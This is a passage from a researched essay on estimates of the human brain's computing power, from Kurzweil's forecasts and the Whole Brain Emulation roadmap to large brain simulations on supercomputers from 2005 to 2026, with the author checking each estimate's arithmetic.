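He told Science Friday that the latest machine on his chart performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.35×10^14 for $1,000, about 75 times less than the appendix had forecast for 2023, and inflation explains less than a factor of two of the gap. (He also said that the figure had risen 75-quadrillionfold since 1939, which would make it about four times higher.)

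Whether the forecast succeeded therefore depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. If the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, $1,000 of hardware matched it at about the time Kurzweil had predicted. But he had based the prediction on 10^16, and the hardware was still about six doublings short of that figure. At 16 months per doubling, it would get there in about 2031.

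Kurzweil also used the figure to date the Singularity, his term for a profound transformation of human abilities as people merge with machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new hardware would add 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion people at 10^16 each. Kurzweil placed the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 alone to buy 10^26 and a year's production to exceed all human brains a billion times over. He set the date at 2045 on this basis, although his own appendix reaches 10^26 only in 2049.

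AI Impacts found it unclear why a billionfold excess should be the threshold, or why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not already be transformative. The group also noted that the argument compares the machines built in one year with all living brains, when it should use the total number of machines in operation. (It thought the difference would probably be small.)

With a brain figure of 10^14, hardware would reach the billionfold threshold four or five years earlier by the appendix's formula, while the slower fall in prices would delay it. In 2024, Kurzweil still gave 2045 as the date. The threshold was so loosely defined that neither change forced him to revise that date.

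### Hall's scale of human equivalents

In *Beyond AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall turned the disagreement over the brain's computing power into a set of named units. He later reprinted the passage in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, short for "human equivalent processing power". Hall rated computing power by the exponent of operations per second. ENIAC scored 3.7, a top personal computer of 2007 about 11, and a person calculating with pencil and paper about minus 2.

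He rated the brain by adding the exponents for up to 10^11 neurons, up to 10^4 connections per neuron and up to 100 impulses per second, which gave 17. He lowered this to 16 because the inputs were all maximums and the brain does not run at full power all the time. Subtracting one point is hardly enough, since assuming one impulse per second instead of 100 would lower the rating to 15, and also assuming 1,000 connections instead of 10,000 would lower it to 14.

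| Hall's unit | Rating | Basis | Year a top PC would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 16 | Simulating neurons as they fire | 2027 |
| Moravec | 13.5 | Average of Moravec's 10^13 and 10^14 | 2017 |
| Minsky | 11 | A top PC of 2007 | 2007 |

The years follow from Hall's assumption that computers at a given price gain 2.5 points, or factors of ten, per decade, so a hundredfold difference equals eight years. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing computers were already adequate for AI. He had not estimated the brain's computing power, so Hall looked up the speed of a good PC and used that as Minsky's figure.

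Hall described Kurzweil's 10^16 as the computing power needed to simulate neurons. That fits the 1999 calculation, but by 2005 Kurzweil was using 10^16 for reproducing what brain regions do and 10^19 for simulating neurons in detail. Hall favoured the Moravec unit and had expected a $1,000 machine of that power around 2020. By 2009, graphics chips that performed a couple of trillion operations per second cost about $500, and he thought a hobbyist could already afford one.

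### Why the figure spread

Merkle and Mead had both published the figure of 10^16 about ten years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and neither became famous for it. Kurzweil added a price and a year, predicting that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by about 2020. That prediction is easy to repeat in a news story, and readers can compare it with the computer on their desk.

Kurzweil also repeated the figure for decades in books, in interviews and online. In February 2001, Molloy (2001), a member of the Extropians list, copied out all of Kurzweil's long summary of his forthcoming book in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case the summary disappeared from the web. The publisher of *The Singularity is Nearer* credits Kurzweil's 1999 and 2005 books with inspiring hundreds of books and thousands of articles.

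Checking the figure with round numbers is also likely to confirm it, since 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 impulses per second multiply to exactly 10^16. The course notes *CS123, Intro to AI* give the brain 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, a range centered on 10^16. But the notes also list 86 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections, and firing rates from 0.1 to 200 per second. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 10^13, two orders of magnitude below the bottom of the published range.

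### Criticisms and Kurzweil's replies

Many critics objected that fast hardware would not by itself provide the necessary software. Kurzweil agreed, and in 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. He argued that it would come from reverse engineering the brain, and that scanning resolution and databases of brain data were doubling every year. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil never used the growth in scanning and data to calculate how many years the software would take, so his argument did not show that it would be ready in time.

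In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil cited an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. But the algorithmic gain came from speeding up a method researchers already had, and nobody had a method for general intelligence. And if algorithms can improve this much, an estimate of the brain's computing power is a poor guide to when machines will match human intelligence, because a program 43,000 times more efficient needs a computer only 1/43,000 as powerful.

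By 2024, Kurzweil had better evidence for his view that slow hardware was holding back software. He recalled in *The Singularity is Nearer* that Frank Rosenblatt had told him in 1964 that networks with many layers could overcome the perceptron's limits. Computing did not become cheap enough for such networks until the mid-2010s, and they then led to language models such as GPT-4. Kurzweil had predicted that engineers would copy the brain's circuits, but they trained these networks on large amounts of data instead.

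A second objection concerns the 200 calculations per second at each connection. Using Carlsmith's average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 impulse per second instead would reduce Kurzweil's 2×10^16 to between 10^13 and 10^14. The 200 makes more sense as the number of times per second that a simple program would update every connection, whether or not an impulse had arrived. Kurzweil generally answered doubts about his inputs by saying that exponential growth makes even large errors unimportant, but that holds only while computing prices fall quickly. If they halve every two years, a thousandfold error shifts his predicted date by 20 years instead of eight. If his figure is too high, correcting it would make that date earlier.

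Other critics think Kurzweil oversimplified neurons. Dettmers (2015), a deep learning researcher, questioned both his estimate of the brain's complexity and his assumption that computing power would keep growing as before. Kurzweil had already argued, in 2005 and 2012, that a brain region can be simpler to describe than a single neuron. The physics of a transistor is complicated, but a formula or two can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He added that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and does not process information.

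The comparison with transistors assumes part of what it is meant to prove, that a neuron's internal physics can be ignored. Engineers design digital circuits so that the physics inside each transistor does not affect the answer, but nothing required neurons to evolve that way. Kurzweil cited Mead's work on analog chips, which starts from the idea that nerve tissue computes with the physics of its parts. If that is right, some of the detail Kurzweil wanted to leave out may be part of the computation. He allowed for this with the factor of 1,000 between 10^16 and 10^19, which by the appendix's formula moves the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain from 2023 to about 2031.

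## Estimates by level of biological detail, 2002 to 2015

Before 2002, nearly everyone who estimated the brain's computing power by counting its parts stopped at the synapse. Then a few authors began to count smaller parts, such as dendrite branches and the protein molecules inside cells, and their figures rose to 10^21 and beyond. Counting smaller parts raises an estimate because there are more of them and because they change faster, so a computer has to update them more often. A synapse may receive one impulse per second, while parts of a protein can move within a nanosecond.

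### Thagard's protein molecules

The philosopher Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argued that Kurzweil and Moravec had underestimated the brain because they ignored its chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and many of them work as switches, which other proteins turn on or off by attaching a phosphate group. Neurons also influence each other through hormones, which travel in the blood and can reach cells far beyond the few thousand that a neuron has synapses with. Thagard did not know how many neurons one hormone-releasing neuron could affect, so he supposed a million:

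10^17 proteins × 10^6 influences = 10^23 calculations per second

The first number is an arithmetic error. Thagard got it by multiplying a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons, which makes 10^20, so his own inputs lead to 10^26. Neither number is a rate. Kurzweil had multiplied his connections by 200 calculations per second, but Thagard multiplied one count by another and called the result calculations per second. In effect he assumed one calculation per second for every pairing of a protein with an influence. Some of the chemistry he described is much slower, including neuropeptides (small signalling molecules) whose effects last for hours or days.

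Thagard made the figure conditional on two assumptions and acknowledged that it might not be legitimate to count each protein as a processor. He had stronger evidence that chemistry affects thought. Hormones and neurotransmitters alter mood, and mood alters how people solve problems and make decisions. Patients with damage to the links between the brain's emotional and reasoning areas make poor decisions, even though their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact.

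Even so, a computer would not necessarily have to follow each molecule. Caffeine makes people more alert by blocking receptors for adenosine, and a model might capture that with a single number for the caffeine level in each brain region. Thagard himself compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes.

Carlsmith gives a general reason to leave most molecules out. Events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore ignore or summarise everything else. How simple the summary can be is still an open question, and it can't be settled by counting proteins.

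### Tuszynski's microtubules

The highest single figure came from a talk. In July 2006 the physicist Jack Tuszynski spoke at a workshop on nanotechnology in Vermont about microtubules, protein tubes built from pairs of molecules called dimers. Tuszynski (2006) estimated how many states a dimer can be in. Each of its two tails can stand up or lie flat, which makes four combinations. He allowed four more states for the position of an electron and two for the dimer's energy, which depends on a fuel molecule called GTP. The rest is multiplication:

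States per dimer: 4 × 4 × 2 = 32

Dimers per microtubule: 13 per ring × 1,250 rings = 16,250

Storage: about 100 kilobytes per microtubule, or 1 gigabyte per neuron

Whole brain: 10^10 neurons × 10^9 bytes = 10^19 bytes

Rate: 10^19 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 FLOP/s

Tuszynski called this conservative. He seems to have counted 32 states as 32 bits, which gives 65 kilobytes per microtubule before rounding. But 32 states can store only 5 bits, so each microtubule would hold about 10 kilobytes and the total should be ten times lower.

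That correction matters much less than his assumption that every change of state is a useful computation. By Landauer's principle, the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would need about 30 megawatts if each of the 10^28 operations per second erased one bit. Changes that erase nothing could avoid this cost, so the tails could flip that often without violating the principle. But most of the flipping can't be ordinary computation, in which each result overwrites an earlier one.

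The energy supply is also in dispute. *Revisiting the microtubule based quantum models of mind*, Georgiev's critique of earlier models by Tuszynski and others, concludes that GTP cannot provide the energy for computation in stable microtubules. Removing the two GTP states from the 2006 calculation would take away only one bit in five, but without a power source there may be no computation to count. Tuszynski and his co-authors were more careful in a book chapter, *The Dendritic Cytoskeleton as a Computational Device*, which calls an active role for microtubules in the neuron's computations a "working hypothesis".

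### Sarpeshkar's filters

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar still counted synapses in 2010 but assumed more computation at each one. Carlsmith reports that Sarpeshkar used 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 impulses per second, which gives 1.2×10^15 synaptic operations per second. Sarpeshkar's total was at least 6×10^16 FLOP/s, or 50 FLOPs for each arriving impulse. One of these multiplies the impulse by the synaptic weight, and 40 calculate how the synapse's response rises and fades. That leaves about nine for learning and for determining whether the neuron fires.

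Most of the estimate therefore depends on the 40. Carlsmith thought the timing of a synapse's response could plausibly affect when a neuron fires, and so what the brain can do. Two of the experts he consulted thought a model could summarise these responses fairly easily or leave them out.

If the synapses on one part of a neuron all have responses of the same shape, and these simply add up, a program can also reduce the computation by summing the incoming impulses first and calculating the rise and fall once for the whole group. At best it would do this once per neuron, which would bring the total down to about 10^16. Sarpeshkar's firing rate may also be too high. With Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 impulse per second, 50 FLOPs per impulse gives 1.2×10^15 to 1.2×10^16 FLOP/s.

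### Dettmers's dendrites

The estimate that Dettmers published on his blog in 2015 is about 18,000 times higher than Sarpeshkar's. He based it on dendritic spikes, surges of voltage that start in a branch of a dendrite and can help to trigger the neuron. He argued that they make a single neuron comparable to a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network that recognises images by applying small filters to them. His calculation was:

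86 billion neurons × 200 updates per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s

Multiplying the two brackets together overstates the work, because it counts an operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could process the synapses on each branch, reduce them to a few numbers and then combine the branches. The work would then grow with the number of synapses plus the number of branches. With one operation for each, and no extra operations for past time steps, the total is 1.8×10^17 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times less. If synapses are processed only when an impulse arrives, about once per second, the total falls to around 5×10^15 FLOP/s.

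Dettmers's choice of five time steps is also doubtful. He based it on the 80 to 200 milliseconds people need to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. But that is how long the whole visual system takes, not how long one neuron keeps track of its inputs. Five video frames also last 167 milliseconds, while five steps at the calculation's rate of 200 updates per second last only 25.

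Dettmers wrote that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation, but his own synapse counts suggest otherwise. He put about 10^13 synapses in the cerebellum, nearly all of them on its 100 million large Purkinje cells, and at least ten times as many in the cerebrum.

He considered his figure a lower bound because it left out learning, gene regulation, electrical synapses, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and much else. Later research has supported his view that dendrites do a good deal of processing. The magazine Nautilus describes a study in which an artificial network needed seven layers of 128 units each to imitate one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. The neuron's output depended on where and when each input arrived. But the size of a network that learns to imitate a cell in full is not a measure of the minimum computation needed to do the cell's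 job, and it does not support pairing every synapse with every branch.

Dettmers concluded from his estimate that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. By his reckoning, the fastest computer of 2013 ran at 5.8×10^14 FLOP/s on practical work, almost two million times too slow to match his estimate for the brain. He called it "rather arrogant" to expect that better algorithms would let a machine match the brain with much less computing. He accepted that AI need not replicate everything in the brain, just as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird, and said the real question was how much it must replicate.

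### The roadmap's ladder

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate the human brain at eight levels of biological detail. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

How much detail an emulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer program will do from its bits, without following the electrons in the chip, because the bits behave the same way whatever the individual electrons do. In turbulent water, by contrast, small eddies affect large ones, so a description at any level has to account for what happens below it. If the brain has a level like the bits in a computer, a model at that level can leave out everything smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible without such a level. They knew that stimulating a single neuron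 can sometimes influence an animal's decision, so small events do not always average out.

They adapted a list of eleven levels from John Fiala, one of the participants. For eight of them they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time:

number of items × operations per item × time steps per second = FLOP/s

| Level | Items | Operations per item | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
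|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model (groups of neurons) | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network (single neurons and their impulses) | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (voltages and currents along each neuron) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome (plus concentrations of small molecules) | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteome (plus concentrations of proteins) | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
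| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes within the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

In the electrophysiology row, a compartment is a piece of neuron short enough to have a single voltage. Each neuron has about 10,000 compartments, and the program updates each one 10,000 times per second, using 1,000 operations per update. For the brain's 10^15 compartments, that comes to 10^22 operations per second.

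In the table, the total rises by 28 orders of magnitude from the population model to single molecules. The number of items accounts for 12 of these, the operations per item for 3, and the time steps for 13. The time steps contribute the most because molecules move so quickly that simulating them requires very short steps.

Carlsmith pointed out that the table's figure of 10^18 for a spiking network seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the table, because multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 operations and 1,000 steps gives 10^19. Using the 10^11 neurons instead of the connections would give 10^15.

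The electrophysiology figure has a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom said that simulating a compartment for one millisecond takes 1,000 operations, but they multiplied this by 10,000 steps per second. A second has 1,000 milliseconds, so on a literal reading the result is 10^21. In an appendix they gave 1.2×10^18 for much the same kind of model, at 1,200 operations per compartment, apparently without multiplying by the number of steps. If those 1,200 operations also cover one millisecond, the appendix figure becomes 1.2×10^21, which is close to the result of the literal reading.

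Errors of one order of magnitude are small compared with the gaps between levels, and Sandberg and Bostrom said they were making only order-of-magnitude estimates. These errors matter more when someone takes the estimate for a single level, such as 10^18, as the brain's computing power.

### The workshop poll

To narrow the range, the organisers informally polled the workshop participants. Most seemed to think an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought early emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes, which would take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s, although later ones could use less detail once people understood the basics.

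The result is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith noted, strong selection effects probably determined who attended. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, including Merkle, Freitas, Leitl and Hanson, who had all been writing about nanotechnology or uploading since the 1990s. People who thought emulation was impossible, or that the question made no sense, had less reason to come.

The poll was also about copying a particular brain, which Fiala thought required at least a spiking network and others thought required at least electrophysiology. It therefore doesn't show how much computing the participants thought a machine would need to match human abilities.

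Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a better way to settle the matter, by simulating the same small piece of tissue at several levels of detail to find out how much could be removed before its behaviour changed.

### Dates for a million-dollar machine

The roadmap also gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. To estimate these years, Sandberg and Bostrom projected that the processing power a dollar buys would grow tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

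The dates for a $1 million supercomputer appear to be for one that costs about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom started the supercomputer trend from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. But they also give 2008 as the date for a $1 million machine of the same speed, and their later dates follow from that starting point. The last column below applies their own formula for supercomputer prices to a $1 million budget, which makes every date seven or eight years later.

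| Level | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, corrected to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| Proteome | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
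| Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

Prices in 2020 fit the corrected trend best. Carlsmith put the V100, a graphics chip widely used in AI, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000, so $1 million would have bought about 10^16. The corrected trend gives 1.8×10^16 for that year. The trend for ordinary computers gives less than 3×10^14, and by the published supercomputer dates $1 million should already have bought 10^18. (The chip's rating is for less precise arithmetic than supercomputer tests use, so the match is partly luck.)

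Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that full emulation of a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if a model at the level of electrophysiology is detailed enough. Unlike Zanichelli and colleagues, who wrote later, they expected processing power to be a more serious obstacle than memory. They thought a spiking network would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory and an electrophysiological model about 10,000, and that $1 million would buy enough memory for either by 2019.

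## Brain simulations on supercomputers and neuromorphic machines, 2005 to 2026

Since 2005 researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a mouse cortex, a cat cortex and eventually a human brain. These runs show how much hardware a particular model needs, which earlier estimators could only calculate. The results are easy to misread, because a computer with enough memory for a brain-sized network can still take minutes or days to simulate one second of its activity.

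### What a large run measures

A simulation program typically updates every neuron in time steps of 0.1 or 1 millisecond and delivers each impulse, after a delay, to the neurons it reaches. Most large runs use point neurons, which represent each cell by a single voltage and leave out its branches. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments.

A computer's memory largely determines how big a network it can simulate. The slowdown factor, the number of seconds the computer takes to compute one second of brain activity, measures the simulation's speed. News reports tended to give the size and leave out the slowdown. In 2013 a team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network with roughly 1% of the brain's connections. Mcowan (2013), in *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain*, described this as about 1% of the brain's "raw processing power". But the computer needed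 40 minutes for each simulated second, a slowdown factor of 2,400. If processing power means work per second, the simulation reached only about 1/240,000 of the brain's.

### Izhikevich's run and Blue Brain

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network the size of a human brain on 27 October 2005. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his account. The network had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, arranged like the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. It produced rhythms similar to those of real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

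Even at one byte each, the synapses would have filled a petabyte, far more than such a cluster could hold, so Izhikevich's program recomputed the wiring as it ran instead of storing it. It could do this because, as Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* notes, the model left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning. Izhikevich did not claim to have built a brain, and was more interested in finding the smallest and simplest one that shows intelligence.

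The Blue Brain project started the same year with a different aim. IBM supplied a Blue Gene/L supercomputer to the Swiss university EPFL, where the neuroscientist Henry Markram wanted to simulate brain tissue in realistic detail. According to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, an early test with 25,000 simple neurons took 60 seconds. By 2015 the project had reconstructed a third of a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex, with about 30,000 cells and 36 million synapses. Hebrew University's *Towards a digital brain* says each cell had about 500 compartments, and that finding the voltage in each compartment meant solving more than ten equations. Each time step therefore required solving at least 150 million equations, for a circuit with about one three-millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

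Markram's public claims went much further. In a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, praises the realism of Blue Brain's neurons but criticises their wiring. Nobody had mapped the connections of the cortex, so Markram's team placed synapses at random where branches touched. Seung also thought the project lacked a clear test of success.

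### IBM's cat-scale simulation

A separate IBM group in California, led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, simulated larger networks of much simpler neurons. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, hoping to get brain-like chips. Modha (2009) reports in *Archives for 2009* that the group simulated 8 million neurons in December 2006, which it counted as 40% of a mouse cortex, running ten times slower than real time. In April 2007 it simulated a rat-sized network of 56 million neurons.

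In November 2009 the group announced a network with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more of each than it estimated for a cat's cortex. The largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. The model treated each neuron as a point, but its synapses could change through learning, and its wiring followed statistics from cat cortex. It ran on Dawn, a computer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The simulations were roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain, depending on the run. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing.

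Berkeley Lab, a partner in the project, called the simulation "near real-time". Fischetti, in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, wrote that IBM had completely simulated the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. According to MyJoyOnline, other writers concluded that IBM's computers could reproduce a cat's "thinking power", although the comparison with a cat was based on a count of neurons in one part of the brain.

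### Markram's protest

On 23 November Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) covered the letter the next day, and jbenet (2012) posted the full text. Markram called the announcement a hoax and a "PR stunt". He objected that the simulated neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, the pores that carry a cell's electrical currents, and that the result was not close to even an ant's brain in complexity. He also said it was no technical advance, because existing programs such as NEST could do the same on a big enough machine.

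IBM said it had matched a cat's cortex only in scale. Five days before the letter, Modha had written that the simulated rat "does not sniff cheese" and the simulated cat does not chase the rat. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected journalists who called the simulation a cat brain. The magazine also quoted Ben Chandler, a researcher on a competing DARPA team, who doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors and was impressed by how evenly IBM had divided the work among the processors.

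Markram was right that the network was nothing like a cat's brain, but Modha had not said it was. Later events favour IBM on the technical point. NEST did not pass a billion neurons until 2013, after its developers had spent about four years adapting it to the K computer and had designed new ways to store the network.

Blue Brain had also attracted misleading headlines. Mind Hacks' *Media cat and mouse game with brain simulations* (2009) recalls reports that it had simulated a "mouse brain", although it aimed to model small columns of cortex. Seung thought Markram's attack also raised doubts about Blue Brain, Markram's own project, since anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain.

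The disagreement about neurons is the part of the dispute that matters most for estimates of the brain's computing power. If a neuron's branches and ion channels affect what a brain can do, a computing requirement based on point neurons is too low.

### From a slowdown factor to a requirement

IBM used the cat-scale run to estimate what a human cortex would need. Its model was about 4.5% of the size of the human cortex, counted by synapses. Dawn could perform 0.5×10^15 FLOP/s and ran the model 83 times slower than real time. The calculation has two steps:

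Same network in real time: 0.5×10^15 FLOP/s × 83 = 4.2×10^16 FLOP/s

Whole human cortex in real time: 4.2×10^16 FLOP/s ÷ 0.045 = 9.2×10^17 FLOP/s

IBM stated that a near real-time simulation at human scale would require "over 1 EFLop/s", or more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and predicted that it might be possible in 2019. The same scaling increases the memory from 144 terabytes to 3.2 petabytes, compared with the 4 petabytes IBM specified.

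The method assumes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of synapses, although larger networks also require more messages between processors. It covers only the cortex and leaves out the cerebellum. It also counts every operation the machine could have done in that time, including those it didn't do because it was waiting for data.

### Sequoia and the K computer

In 2012 Modha's group passed the DARPA programme's target of 10^14 synapses, which was chosen to resemble the number in the human brain. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a network of 530 billion neurons and 1.37×10^14 synapses on Sequoia, another supercomputer at Livermore. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so Sequoia took about 13 minutes to simulate half a second of activity in 500 one-millisecond steps.

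The model represented IBM's planned TrueNorth chip, with long-distance wiring based on a macaque monkey's brain. Its neurons averaged about 260 synapses each, compared with thousands in a real brain. Wong and colleagues wrote that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012) repeated that caveat but still called it the most powerful brain simulation ever. It also gave the neuron count as 10 billion, which was DARPA's target.

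The K computer, at the Japanese institute RIKEN, simulated a smaller network of 1.73 billion point neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, but used more memory per synapse. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) says each synapse between excitatory neurons had 24 bytes, enough to describe its changes accurately. The simulation used 82,944 processors and about a petabyte of memory. RIKEN said the neurons were randomly connected and the run was meant to test the technology, not to teach anything new about the brain. Markus Diesmann, who led the team, expected exascale computers, which reach 10^18 FLOP/s, to be able to simulate the whole brain neuron by neuron.

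### Mouse and human scale, 2024 to 2026

The Digital Brain project in China later simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons (2025) describes the simulation in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* as a basic model that ran 120 times slower than real time because the connections between the GPUs limited its speed.

In November 2025 a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Its neurons have multiple compartments, and simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The Allen Institute presents the model as a way to watch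 damage from diseases such as Alzheimer's spread through a network (*One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*).

This detail takes a lot of computing power, as a run with simpler neurons shows. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated 32 areas of macaque cortex with 24.2 billion synapses, nearly as many as the mouse model. They used point neurons, and the simulation ran on 32 GPUs only 15 times slower than real time. The mouse model ran more slowly than that on 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes.

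Golosio and colleagues also projected that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, could use their software to hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Their largest simulations used 1,024 GPUs on a different machine, Leonardo in Italy. For bigger networks, they had four processes build their share of the connections and measured the time and memory this took, but didn't simulate any activity. Futurism reported the projection as a demonstration that a network matching the human cortex could run on JUPITER.

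In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran a full human-scale simulation, with 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 nodes of China's exascale LineShine supercomputer. They derived the large-scale wiring from brain scans and, like Izhikevich, saved memory by regenerating synapses when needed. They claim that human-brain models are now practical for studying brain disorders and testing ideas for treatment.

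CerebroSim sustained 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s. This would equal the computing power needed for a real-time simulation only if CerebroSim ran as fast as a living brain. If it ran ten times slower, a real-time simulation would need 2.4×10^17 FLOP/s.

### What the runs imply about computing power

IBM's method gives very different answers when applied to the other runs. The last column of the table shows each machine's rated speed multiplied by its slowdown factor and scaled to 10^14 synapses. The assumed rates are two operations per clock cycle for Izhikevich's processors and 10^13 FLOP/s for each GPU.

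| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown factor | Implied FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's cluster, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | Spiking, no learning | 4,300,000 | 7×10^16 |
| IBM on Dawn, 2009 | 1.6×10^9 | 8.6×10^12 | Point, with learning | 83 | 5×10^17 |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 5.3×10^11 | 1.4×10^14 | TrueNorth's simplified neurons | 1,542 | 2×10^19 |
| NEST on the K computer, 2013 | 1.7×10^9 | 1.0×10^13 | Point, with learning | 2,400 | 2×10^20 |
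| Digital Brain, 2024 | 8.6×10^10 | 4.8×10^13 | Simple spiking | 120 | 4×10^19 |
| Macaque cortex on 32 GPUs, 2025 | 4.1×10^6 | 2.4×10^10 | Point | 15 | 2×10^19 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9×10^6 | 2.6×10^10 | Multi-compartment | 32 | 5×10^22 |

IBM's figure is lower here than in its publication because IBM assumed a human cortex of about 1.9×10^14 synapses. Even excluding the detailed mouse model, the results differ by a factor of about 3,000. Every row refers to the same brain, so most of that difference must come from the programs, the machines and choices such as the length of a time step.

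Much of each machine's rated speed goes unused. The LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim could in theory perform 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, and the program used about 1% of that. Feng and colleagues cite the developers' estimate that the mouse model reached 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s on Fugaku. This is less than 2% of the machine's rated speed, which GeekWire (2025) puts at over 4×10^17 FLOP/s. Using the achieved speed instead of the rated speed lowers the mouse model's implied figure from 5×10^22 to 9×10^20.

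The reason is that impulses are tiny messages with scattered destinations. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. An earlier IBM run shows the waste clearly. *10^14* (Modha 2012) reports 16 trillion synapses and an average of 8.1 impulses per second, simulated 388 times slower than real time. The machine therefore handled about 3.3×10^11 synaptic operations per second. Its rated speed was about 3.4×10^15 FLOP/s, or 10,000 FLOPs for every impulse arriving at a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100.

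Counting the operations a model needs gives a lower total than most of the figures in the table. Schons estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations per second, which comes to 8.6×10^16 to 8.6×10^17 per second for 86 billion neurons.

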